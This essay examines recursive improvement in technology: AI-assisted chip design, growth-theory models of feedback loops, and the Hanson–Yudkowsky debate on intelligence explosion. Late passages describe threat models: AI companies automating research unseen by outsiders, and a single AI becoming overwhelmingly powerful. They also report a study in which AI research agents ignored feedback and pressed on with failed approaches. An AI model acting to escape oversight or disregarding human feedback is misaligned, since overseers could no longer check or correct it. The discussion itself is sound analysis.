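The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published this backward method in 1970. It became routine in AI research only around 2010, with Theano, a free program from the University of Montreal. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives Theano and its successors part of the credit for the rise of deep learning, along with huge datasets and graphics chips. Once software had replaced derivation by hand, better software could still shorten the calculation, but it couldn't save researchers that work a second time.

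### AlphaChip and its critics

In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its AI system could place the large blocks of a chip in under six hours. The system, later named AlphaChip, places one block at a time and then receives a higher score for shorter wires and less crowding. Over many attempts it learns which placements score well. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that Google used AlphaChip for three generations of its AI chips, the TPUs. AlphaChip handled more of the layout each time, and its layouts had shorter wires on average than those by Google's engineers.

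In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce Google's AlphaChip method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov, another specialist in chip design, argued that the Google team had not published enough detail for anyone to check its results. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip practises on other chips, and had given it much less computing power.

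These results are compatible because Google compared AlphaChip with its engineers, while the San Diego group compared its own version of AlphaChip with other programs. AlphaChip may well have improved the TPUs even if another program could have improved them just as much. Outsiders cannot settle the question on the TPUs because Google keeps their designs secret.

Markov does see uses for AI, many of them mundane. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, he gave the example of the wiring that carries power across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe this wiring only in ordinary English, and AI could turn the description into a form that design software can use. The same article reports that customers had used an AI tool from Synopsys, one of the three big makers of chip design software, in more than a hundred tape-outs, with power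 savings of up to 25 per cent.

### AlphaEvolve and the search for better circuits

In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, other software tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. After tests confirmed that the smaller circuit gave the same answers, Google put it into an upcoming TPU. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system was a regular tool in TPU design, and Substrate, a chipmaking company, had used it to make its lithography calculations several times faster.

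Researchers at Berkeley built a system called ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve to improve how a processor manages its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the cache is full, the processor needs a rule for what to throw out. In two days ArchAgent found a rule that let the processor do 5.3 per cent more work per clock cycle than the previous best on a set of Google's own tasks. On an older set of tests that researchers had worked on for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. Daily progress was about fifty times slower, although the two sets of tests differ enough to make that figure rough. AI sped up the search, but good rules still became harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones.

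### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most thoroughly documented chip of this kind is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run its models. At a conference in August 2026, OpenAI compared circuits that engineers had designed with AI help with human-designed versions. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists the results:

| Part of the chip | Gain over human design |
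|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers | 56% better |
| Block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers | 21% better |
| Accumulator for 32-bit numbers | 10% better |
| Matrix units | 10% less area |
| Units that apply one operation to many numbers | 8% less area |

"Better" here means better on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The gains shrink as the parts get larger. A 56 per cent better multiplier improves a whole matrix unit only slightly, because the unit also has to store and move numbers.

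AI helped write the software too. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that for selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The team had designed the chip to behave predictably so that AI could program it more easily.

OpenAI took nine months to go from the first circuit code to tape-out. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the usual time was 18 months to two years (*‘This is how AI should be used’*). Other accounts measure from an earlier point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* gives just under 20 months from the concept to working silicon.

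By Xataka's figures, the project took about 11 months on top of the nine months of work that AI shortened most. If those 11 months would have been needed anyway, the whole project would normally have taken 29 to 35 months, so AI and a good team cut it by 31 to 43 per cent. Even if AI had done the nine months' work instantly, OpenAI would still have needed about 11 months for each new chip.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving to credit to AI. The design team averaged fewer than a hundred people, and Ho stressed how talented they were. AI helped much more with the code, which resembles ordinary software, than with the physical layout, which Broadcom and human engineers mostly handled. The speed may also have made the first version of the chip less efficient, since a revised version reportedly did up to 25 per cent more work per watt. But Ho said that OpenAI's models improved enormously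 during the project, so his engineers finished with much better tools than they started with.

### Designing other companies' chips

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had used the same approach with the chipmaker AMD. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* says that the models improved circuits in AMD's next graphics chip by up to 14 per cent on the combined measure, and did a year's worth of ordinary design work in under five months. If chips improved on that measure as fast as transistor numbers grew, doubling every two years, a 14 per cent gain would be worth

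24 × log₂ 1.14 ≈ 4.5 months

of normal progress. This is a useful amount, and it comes on top of whatever the factory achieves. To speed up the long-run trend, however, AI would have to find such gains again and again in circuits it has already improved.

OpenAI also asked its models to speed up two small open-source processors. A design scored nothing if it failed to work or took up more than 16 times the original area. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, got the best results at the lowest cost. The models did better when they designed a processor from its specification than when they modified existing code. Companies that closed the design productivity gap by reusing old blocks may therefore have kept compromises that a fresh design would avoid.

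The big design-software companies now sell agents that run a series of tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), older programs with well-understood behaviour still check every proposal the agents make. The companies measure time saved from different starting points, so their figures do not show which agent is fastest. Synopsys plans a general release of its agents at the end of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* notes that people will still approve the work at set points.

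Architect Labs has gone furthest in removing people from the design stage. Two human architects wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI then wrote and checked the circuit code in under two weeks. The company has not sent the design to a factory, so Redwood runs only on a reprogrammable chip that imitates its circuits. In that form it can run AI models with more than a billion parameters. The company projects that the finished chip will deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer.

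All of these projects are weak recursion in Ball's sense, because people choose what to build and direct the work. The loop from AI to chips and back to AI is also only partly closed. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training models, so OpenAI still needs Nvidia's chips to train better models. Jalapeño can run the models that help engineers design its successors, but in August 2026 OpenAI expected to install only a limited number of the chips by the end of the year. The second generation was already far along, so its engineers must have done most of that work with AI running on other companies' chips.

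## When does such a feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Chips improved at a nearly steady rate for fifty years. Cornish engines improved for about 35 years and then slowed, and a compiler that translates itself stops improving after two rounds. All three had feedback loops, so knowing that a loop exists is not enough to predict what it will do. To analyze how such loops behave, economists usually start from a growth equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

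### Jones's growth equation

Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes what happens when more people join the search. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. It is often lower because people duplicate one another's work, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent *φ* describes how progress so far affects progress now. Earlier discoveries can supply tools and knowledge, which raises *φ*, or use up the easy improvements, which lowers it.

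*φ* is an elasticity. If a technology is one per cent better, the amount it gains in a year changes by *φ* per cent. If research effort stays fixed, each doubling of the technology multiplies its growth rate by 2^(*φ* − 1).

| *φ* | Growth rate at the start | After one doubling | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
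| 1.5 | 10% | 14.1% | 20% | 28.3% |

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on its elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the speed of improvement when the technology gets 1% better. If the elasticity is below one, the technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and above one, the percentage growth rate itself rises. Kremer's equation for world population has an elasticity of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

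When *φ* is 0.5, doubling the technology raises its absolute annual gain by about 40 per cent but lowers its percentage gain. Whether this counts as recursive gain therefore depends on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms, as it did for lead screws.

### The condition for acceleration

The basic equation leaves out any help that the technology gives its own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the equation, mainly to study AI. The paper examines when a technology shows self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as people and money stop growing.

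Their method is to trace every route by which a technology affects its own improvement, multiply the elasticities along each route, and add up the results. The direct route has strength *φ*. Another route runs through research: technical progress makes the product more capable, and a more capable product adds to research effort. Let *n* be the percentage rise in capability from one per cent of technical progress, and *m* the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more capability. The total elasticity is then *φ* + *λmn*, and growth accelerates if this exceeds one. When *φ* is below one, the condition can be rearranged as

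*λ*/(1 − *φ*) × *m* × *n* > 1.

The first factor is the return to research, written *r*. Its great convenience is that nobody needs to know *λ* or *φ* to estimate it. If a technology has grown at a steady percentage rate, its yearly gains must have grown at that rate too. Write *g* for the growth rate of the technology and *h* for that of research effort. Then *λh* + *φg* = *g*, so

*r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) = *g*/*h*.

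The condition multiplies its factors, so one weak factor is enough to stop the acceleration. A more accurately bored steam cylinder did not improve the next boring mill, so *m* was close to zero. For chips, *n* fell after about 2004, when extra transistors stopped making existing design programs much faster. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that Good's intelligence explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

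### Research effort and chips

The 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and his colleagues, is the best-known evidence on *r*. They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and compared it with the resulting progress. In fields from farming to chips, sustaining the same percentage growth took more and more effort. For the United States as a whole, they concluded that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

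In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) base their model on these results, setting *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2. That makes *r* one third for the whole economy, so a one per cent rise in research effort produces only a third of a per cent more progress.

Chips did far better. Doubling every two years is growth of 35 per cent a year if the growth compounds continuously. The 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom's team found took a little over forty years, which is about 7 per cent a year. Therefore

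*r* ≈ 35 / 7 = 5.

With a return this high, the rest of the loop could be quite weak. If each one per cent improvement in chips had raised research effort by more than 0.2 per cent, chip progress would have accelerated without any extra researchers. That means each doubling of transistor numbers had to make research teams more than about 15 per cent more productive (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

That sounds easy, since nobody could have designed a modern chip without computers. But Bloom's team measured effort by spending, so their 7 per cent leaves out the help that researchers got from better chips. This help is already part of the history that produced the figure of 5. Let *m* be the strength of the link that really existed, *h* the growth of paid effort, and *r*₀ the return to research when the help from chips counts as effort too. Then *g* = *r*₀(*h* + *mg*), which gives

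*g*/*h* = *r*₀ / (1 − *r*₀*m*) = 5.

Now add an extra link of strength *x*. The loop reaches the threshold when *r*₀(*m* + *x*) = 1, so

*x* = (1 − *r*₀*m*) / *r*₀ = 1/5,

whatever *m* was. The link from better chips to more research therefore had to be 0.2 stronger than it actually was. The same equations show that the real loop fell short. Growth stayed steady while paid effort kept rising, and that is possible only if *r*₀*m* was below one.

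The result depends on how one measures a chip. The table applies the same 7 per cent to four measures.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | *r* | Extra link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 35% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Transistors per mm², 1971–2022 | 26% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Productivity of the American computer and electronics industry, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Clock speed of the fastest desktop processors, 2004–24 | 2.3% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

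The productivity figure comes from Jones and Tonetti and covers much more than chips. But most of the spread comes from the choice of units. A design program gains much more speed from one per cent more clock speed than from one per cent more transistors, so the link is stronger when *r* is lower. Cunningham and colleagues note that changing the scale for AI capability likewise changes the separate elasticities but not the strength of the loop. One can avoid units by saying that each year's progress in chips had to make researchers 7 per cent more productive than it did.

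The 7 per cent figure is less certain than the 35 per cent figure. If effort grew by 10 per cent a year, perhaps because equipment makers and universities expanded faster than the chip companies, *r* would be 3.5 and the extra link would have to exceed 0.29. Chips would still have come fairly close to self-sustaining acceleration, while the economy as a whole was far from it.

### Weak links

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a lathe costs $100 to make, including $20 for machining its parts. A better lathe halves the cost of machining, so the next lathe costs $90. Two more halvings bring the cost to $85 and then $82.50. Even if machining became free, the lathe would still cost $80.

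Better machining thus does less to make lathes cheaper with each loop. At first, a one per cent saving on machining cuts the total cost by 0.2 per cent. After the machining cost has halved three times, it is only $2.50 of the $82.50 total, and the same percentage saving cuts the total by 0.03 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt". A growth spurt can also end because a process nears a natural limit. For example, a machine that is already 50 per cent efficient can at most double its efficiency.

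Casting, fitting and assembly are the *weak links* in this example, meaning necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the gain from improving the others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to computing. People have access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

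Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy rather like the lathe, except that producers can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, describes how easily they can do this. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential. If tasks that earn a share *s* of all income became free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

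They consider software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy, and all cognitive work, which they put at a third. The formula gives these increases in output:

| *σ* | Free software | Free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Much therefore depends on *σ*. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mainly because studies of how firms substitute machines for workers usually find values below one. They also point out that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3 per cent, even as computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computing could easily have replaced other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

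The formula also assumes that people whose work becomes free don't take up other work. If they could all do the remaining tasks equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − *σ*), and free cognitive work would raise output by 78 per cent at a *σ* of 0.3. Few accountants could start work as electricians next week, but many people would train for different jobs over a generation, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures.

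Weak links make losses much larger than gains. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's work. If people become ten times more productive at tasks worth 1 per cent of the economy, output rises by less than 1 per cent, but if they become ten times less productive, it immediately falls by 68 per cent. Their model gives that figure when *σ* is 0.2. At 0.3, the fall would still be 39 per cent.

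### How much did automation contribute?

Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation has been important in the past, despite weak links. In their model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs.

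They then imagine that businesses automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same rate. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the tasks they already did very cheap, but the tasks that had not been automated would have held the economy back. In the lathe example, growth continued because toolmakers found ways to mechanise casting and assembly too.

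The weakest part of the estimate is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines had taken over in each period. Its estimates for private business were about a third in 1950 and four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation went only half as fast, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimated lead has also changed between drafts. It was 5 points or more in an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and 3 or more across the industries studied in the March 2026 version. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November 2026.

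### Two projections of growth

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, which improves machines until they can take over more tasks. As in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if the loop's overall strength is above one. Since *r* is a third, the effect of ideas on output has to be greater than 3.

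The March version puts the strength of the loop at 0.95, just too weak to speed up, if machines keep the lead they have had in American business. The strength would be 2.06 if machines everywhere improved as fast as in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year.

A loop of strength 0.95 is not the same as a feeble one. When population grows by 1 per cent a year, a loop of strength *Φ* (below one) leads in the end to economic growth of

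*Φ* / (1 − *Φ*) per cent a year.

Eventual growth is 1 per cent for a strength of 0.5, 9 per cent for 0.9 and 19 per cent for 0.95. Close to the threshold, a small error in measuring the strength greatly changes the estimate of eventual growth. Halving the estimated pace of automation would bring the strength below 0.6 and eventual growth below 1.5 per cent.

Getting there would take a very long time. In the first projection, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the projection based on computers, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't actually become infinite, so something the model leaves out must intervene before then. In May 2026, Jones showed slightly faster versions, with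 people 15 per cent above trend in 2060 in the first case and growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the second.

Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 5 per cent of tasks could never be automated, free and unlimited output of the other 95 per cent would multiply total output by only about 3.6, with *σ* at 0.3. After that, the economy would grow no faster than people improved at the tasks left to them. If machines could do everything, growth would explode. In the slower projection, the two cases look the same for about 75 years, so we cannot tell from today's growth figures which one lies ahead.

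### Will the last tasks hold out?

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor, a blogger on finance and AI, expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger's case depends on robots that can learn general physical work, after which *σ* would not matter much because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. The industry data in the model end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend.

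This is a forecast about robots more than an objection to the theory. With the same forecast, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce very fast growth. Jones's example on the other side is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline.

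*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is limiting production. Toolmakers did so when they built stronger lathes to suit high-speed steel. But inventors were already working on bottlenecks throughout the period Jones and Tonetti studied, and American growth still averaged about 2 per cent. The objection would justify projecting faster growth only if AI made bottlenecks easier to find and remove than before.

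According to the same essay, the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else. It also leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. These omissions matter a lot for forecasting AI, but less for the model's account of the past, when neither such AI nor digital workers existed on any scale.

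### Loops through several industries

A loop can also pass through several technologies, none of which would accelerate alone. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) worked out the condition under which such a network accelerates, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their result. The method starts with a table of elasticities showing how much each technology speeds up the improvement of every other.

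Take machine tools and steel, with invented numbers. Suppose both improve by 10 per cent a year while people and money stay fixed. The elasticity of each technology's yearly gains is 0.5 with respect to its own level and 0.6 with respect to the other's. The yearly gains then grow by

0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 per cent a year.

Gains that grow by 10 per cent would keep the growth rate constant, so gains that grow by 11 per cent raise it. If steel stopped improving, machine tools would have only the 5 per cent from their own progress, and their growth would slow.

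More generally, let *a* and *d* be the two technologies' effects on themselves, both below one, and *b* and *c* their effects on each other. The pair accelerates if

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

In the example, 0.36 is greater than 0.25. If one of the cross-links weakens from 0.6 to 0.4, the left side drops to 0.24 and the acceleration fails. For any number of technologies, the test is whether the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, a single number that describes the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds one.

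In practice, new metals helped machine tools much more than machine tools helped metals. Better lathes contributed little to the discovery of high-speed steel or carbide, so one cross-link was close to zero, and so was the product *bc*. Coal, iron and steam had links in every direction by the middle of the nineteenth century. But a loop of three links with an elasticity of 0.8 each has a strength of only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so a long loop needs every link to be strong.

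A feedback loop can also run through revenue. A more capable product earns more, which pays for more equipment and researchers to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a loop could produce acceleration through purchases alone, even if no technology directly helped to design its successor. Brown & Sharpe's sales to gunmakers and bicycle makers worked partly in this way, though a fall in orders could quickly reverse the effect.

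Weak links still matter in networks. If steelmaking is slow to improve, that limits how much everyone who needs steel can gain from progress elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a network model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, but only if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. So the disagreement over how soon machines will do the last tasks matters in these models too.

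### The time it takes to go round

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, people have to finish a better machine before they can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it sets a separate limit.

The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*² has an elasticity of 2. If *A* starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year. If each gain instead arrives only at the end of a year, and equals the square of the level at the start of that year, *A* is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This is faster than exponential growth, but *A* never becomes infinite. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, a technology can become infinite by a definite date only if its generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

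The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and they run on the chips that they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. All the doublings together take four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

In Solomonoff's scenario, chips never get harder to improve, and researchers never have to wait for a factory. If building and testing new chips made every doubling of chip speed take at least six months, the third doubling and every later one would take six months. Growth would settle at four times the historical rate, and chips would be 16 times as fast after four years. If the minimum were two years, the doublings would never speed up.

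## How is AI like earlier technologies, and how does it differ?

In Solomonoff's scenario, the researchers are AI systems that run on the chips they improve. Nobody who built a lathe, a steam engine or a computer was in that position. Some people think this makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies, while others think AI will develop much as those technologies did.

### The case for continuity

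Vinding points out that people have always used the newest tools, together with all the older ones, to build the next generation of tools. For decades, engineers have built better machines using computers that make calculations no person could, and growth has continued without an explosion. Even a very large technology company is a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. He expects AI programmers to run short of hardware and energy because relieving one bottleneck exposes another. Improving AI would then mean improving the whole economy, and the question of whether intelligence can explode would amount to whether the economy can grow explosively.

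The claim about tools is a little too strong. Ramsden, for example, did not need the newest boring mill to build his dividing engine. The claim about bottlenecks fits the cases better, since high-speed steel and then carbide could each cut faster than the lathes of the day allowed. But people removed each bottleneck, and machining still became about a hundred times faster in a century. How long a bottleneck lasts depends on the people or AI systems working to remove it.

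Ball made a related case in November 2026. He regards weak recursion, in which people direct the work, as the historical norm, and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, in which a technology develops its successor by itself. He doesn't count humanity as an exception, because each generation leaves more knowledge to the next, but parents don't design better brains for their children. When a company's AI improves faster at well-specified tasks, Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified those tasks, pursuing goals that their managers had chosen.

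This describes AI companies well so far, but we can infer little from it about speed. Ball thinks weak recursion could soon improve AI faster than anything has yet. Writing the specification can also be a small part of a job, as it was for the Redwood chip. If people only wrote specifications, Ball could still call the process weak recursion, but it would have little in common with Maudslay's workshop.

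### A firm that improves its own tools

In the November 2008 posts that open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each round of better tools to make the next. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

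Hanson thought one real project had come close. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computer researcher in California, proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

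Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing happens in the writer's brain, which the software doesn't change. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work went into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would turn out to be 2 per cent. A small group also gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its total progress speeds up by only

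0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per cent.

Both explanations fit the older cases. Brown & Sharpe used its own machines, but it learned what to build from its customers and relied on steelmakers for better cutting tools. Unlike UberTool, it also sold its machines to rivals, as Intel did with its fastest chips.

Knowledge also leaked from one group to another. Hanson thought such leaks were the main reason that farming and industry let many groups prosper at once, whereas a single form of life seems to have displaced all others on Earth. The history of machine tools supports his view. For example, Ramsden published his design, and German manufacturers copied Brown & Sharpe's machines.

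AI companies resemble UberTool more than Intel did, because they can use a new system in their own research before anyone outside sees it. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and AI company staff, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies could automate much of their research this way without outsiders noticing.

AI could speed up as a whole industry without any one firm pulling far ahead. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Engelbart's failure is some evidence about whether one firm could pull far ahead, but much weaker evidence about the pace of an industry, because other people did build the kinds of tools he had imagined, and computing improved enormously.

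### Did earlier loops leave the inventor unchanged?

Yudkowsky's broader argument is that past growth is a poor guide to what happens when an invention changes the mind that made it, because earlier inventions left the inventors' brains as they were. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a better way to store and retrieve memories. For the system, this is an ordinary programming problem. But if it uses the new method for its own memories, it will think differently about the next problem.

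Some of his readers objected that people don't think with their brains alone. Whitworth's gauges, for example, did make ordinary workmen more capable. But they didn't help anyone think of the three-plate method, so they improved only part of the work.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) proposes a test of how strong a feedback loop is, regardless of who directs it: suddenly improve the product and see whether progress speeds up. For example, a man who buys a single bond and spends the interest raises his income once, and finding $10,000 will not raise it further. But if he always invests half of any money he finds, the $10,000 will raise his income year after year.

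Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel. He asked how much more slowly chips would have improved in 2008 if Intel's engineers had had only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had had computers from 2018. He did not work at Intel and admitted that he was guessing, but he expected the doubling time to change from 18 months to something like 19 with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones.

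At that rate, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years, or by 6.7 doublings. If this shortened the doubling time from 18 months to 17, each doubling of computing power made the engineers faster by

(18 / 17)^(1/6.7) − 1 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

By the earlier estimate from Jones's equation, chip progress could have sustained its own acceleration only if each doubling had helped research teams by about 15 per cent more than it did. If Yudkowsky's guess was even roughly right, chips were far from that threshold.

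A reader replied that no one could simulate the newest chips on 1998 computers. Yudkowsky thought Intel would have linked many old computers together, at a cost that would still have been a small part of its spending. The reader's objection is stronger for older computers, since nobody could design a modern chip without any computers. A technology can therefore be essential for making its successor even if a somewhat better version would hardly speed up the work. Vinding is right that computers have long helped to build computers, but this does not show that the feedback loop was strong.

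Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's engineers with imaginary engineers who run on their own chips, much like Solomonoff's. With chips from six doublings in the future, they would work 2⁶ = 64 times as fast. A problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years would hold them up for about eight weeks. This assumes that their robots, instruments and factories speed up as much as they do, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. Hanson objected that the scenario left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. He also pointed out that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, as Jones's equation shows.

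Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would either stop improving or improve explosively, within weeks or even hours. He thought anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Growth at a constant percentage rate does need this, but Jones's equation also allows improvement that slows without stopping or accelerates gently. If the loop's total elasticity is 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, the tenth still takes more than six months, and the first ten take about seven and a half years.

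He also appealed to evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet it is far more capable than a chimpanzee's, so evolution doesn't seem to have met sharply diminishing returns. One reader suggested that conditions may have favoured intelligence unusually strongly while human brains were evolving. It is also unclear what brain evolution implies for AI, which researchers improve by quite different methods.

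### Who supplies the ideas?

Chan and colleagues accept that better chips helped engineers make better design tools. They think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research process, so each advance would speed up more of the work behind the next.

A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose machines do a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks have to follow one another, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

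1 / (1 − *s*).

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from human work |

Earlier technologies also did part of the work of producing their successors, so AI differs only in degree if it does a larger share. Software, for example, took over the drawing, wiring and much of the checking of chips, and engineers did the rest. Even if a machine did 90 per cent of the work behind its successor, people could still limit the pace of the project. At 100 per cent the difference becomes one of kind, because people no longer limit the pace.

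Chan and colleagues also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. They infer that having many more or faster researchers could speed progress up a lot. Yudkowsky's test applies the same reasoning to computers. But a shortage can do much more harm than a surplus does good, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

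Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is. A loop that runs without people needs a signal to replace their judgement of what counts as better, and something has to produce that signal and change it when necessary. In coding and mathematics, a computer can often check answers, and training on such answers has greatly improved AI in those fields. Open-ended research is harder to check. In a study from the summer of 2026, AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished conference submissions, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they ignored feedback and carried on when an approach had clearly failed.

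That study tested the models available at the time, and other results are more favourable to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. So people no longer supply all the ideas the way they did for lathes and steam engines, although AI's abilities are uneven.

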